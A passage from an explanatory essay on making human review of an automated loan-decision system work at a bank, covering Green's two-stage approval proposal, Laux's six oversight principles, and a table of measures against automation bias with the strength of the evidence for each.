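In the top left and bottom right cells, an agency may let the algorithm advise people only if rigorous research shows that this improves decisions. An ordinary loan might belong in the bottom left, if the lender only needs to judge whether the customer will repay. A public loan for someone in hardship belongs further to the right, because the lender also has to weigh that person's need.

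The agency must then show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the algorithm. If review does not work in these tests, the agency is not allowed to rely on it. The agency must also plan how to monitor review after adopting the algorithm.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body examines the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The departments must publish a report, and the council discusses it at a public meeting.

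This proposal deals with false comfort better than any change to the loan desk could, because a promise of human review no longer counts as evidence that the review works. It also makes it harder for leaders to blame their staff for a system the leaders chose. But the proposal is slow and untested as a whole. Laboratory results may not carry over to an office, and a public meeting may attract people with strong opinions and little interest in error rates. A private bank also has no city council to answer to, so a regulator would have to take that role.

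Delay can do harm too. If officers working alone get 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong and would get 105 wrong with the system, a bank that handles 1,000 applications a month makes 570 extra mistakes in six months of waiting. The bank can't know those figures before testing the system. It could shorten the wait by first introducing the system in a few randomly chosen branches, where it would check every refusal carefully, and comparing the results with the other branches.

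### Institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023) starts from the idea in democratic theory that people can trust institutions more safely when they are built to withstand incompetence and self-interest, as elections and independent courts are. He derives six principles for human oversight, which the EDPS summarises. The table shows how they apply to the bank.

| Principle | What it could mean at the bank | Drawback |
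|---|---|---|
| Justification | A detailed report on why the bank needs the system and what it expects from it | The report may sound more certain than the evidence allows |
| Periodic mandates | A different auditor every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | A panel decides whether the system stays in use | Panels are slow and can share a mistake |
| Limited institutional competence | Each oversight body has a narrow remit | Problems can fall between two remits |
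| Justiciability and accountability | Customers can challenge refusals in court | Few people will sue over a small loan |
| Transparency | The bank publishes how well its reviewers did in tests | Customers may find the results hard to interpret |

The principles mainly address conflicts of interest that better training would not remove. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if he understands automation bias well. Transparency would also require the bank to say whether its human review is genuine or symbolic.

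The principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but less experienced. Narrow remits stop any one body from becoming too powerful, but one body needs authority over both the officers' quota and the penalties for overriding. Laux's scheme gives a bank good questions to ask about its arrangements, but no trial has shown that following all six principles reduces wrongful refusals.

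### Doing without the system, or without the review

If none of these measures works, the bank can stop using the system, as the opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine recommends for biases that reviewers can't prevent. This is clearly right if the bank's decisions were fairer and more accurate before it had the system. Otherwise, stopping brings back the officers' earlier mistakes and any prejudices they had. The bank should therefore compare the system with what would replace it, which could be a simpler model or better rules for officers working alone.

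It could also keep the system and drop the review, which would reduce errors when officers add more than they correct. Green accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed.

But when a test shows that review adds errors, the result applies only to the conditions during the test. After a takeover or a fault in the data, the officers might be the first to notice a problem, although the physicians listening to heart sounds mostly did not. Removing review would also take away customers' chance of a hearing before a refusal takes effect. The law limits this option too, since the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions and the AI Act will require oversight of credit assessment.

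The bank could narrow the review instead of abolishing it. Suppose the system recommends granting 700 of 1,000 loans and refusing 300. If officers read only the refusals, they could spend more than 13 minutes on each file instead of four, in the same total time. An officer would then be much more likely to understand the tax returns of someone like the carpenter. The bank would have to accept the bad loans that officers would have stopped, and would still need a lawful basis for approving loans automatically. The better choice depends on whether officers are good at catching wrong refusals, so the bank should test that first.

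The table matches the measures to the problems they are meant to solve.

| Cause of poor review | Measure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undue trust in the system | Warnings that stress errors | Moderate in experiments, but warned people still did worse than unaided people in one |
| Undue trust, or ignorance of how the system fails | Training with real failures | Limited: some support, with a risk of too much suspicion |
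| The output is hard to check | Explanations that point to checkable facts | Mixed: they help when checking is easy, and can mislead otherwise |
| The recommendation shapes how the officer reads the file | Judging first | Mixed: several experiments show protection against wrong advice, others none, and accuracy may fall when the advice is right |
| One officer misses an error | A second reviewer, preferably without the score | Weak: a plausible gain that shared exposure reduces |
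| Attention fades because errors are rare | Planted files | Weak for loans: airports use the method, but nobody has tested it on credit files |
| The officer's own prejudice | Matched planted files and audits of overrides by group | Useful for detection, little evidence of a cure |
| Errors that nobody notices | Samples and audits | Sound for finding common errors, weak for rare ones, and too late for most customers affected |
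| Too little time | Fewer files per officer | Indirect: strong where officers can't open the file, uncertain otherwise |
| Fear of blame | Equal accountability for confirmations and overrides | Indirect: accountability reduced errors in a flight simulator |
| An organisation relies on untested review | Green's two stages and Laux's six principles | Strong reasons for testing first, but no trial of either scheme as a whole |
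| Review adds more errors than it removes | Narrowing or removing it, or giving up the system | Good evidence that the problem occurs, but each organisation has to test its own case |
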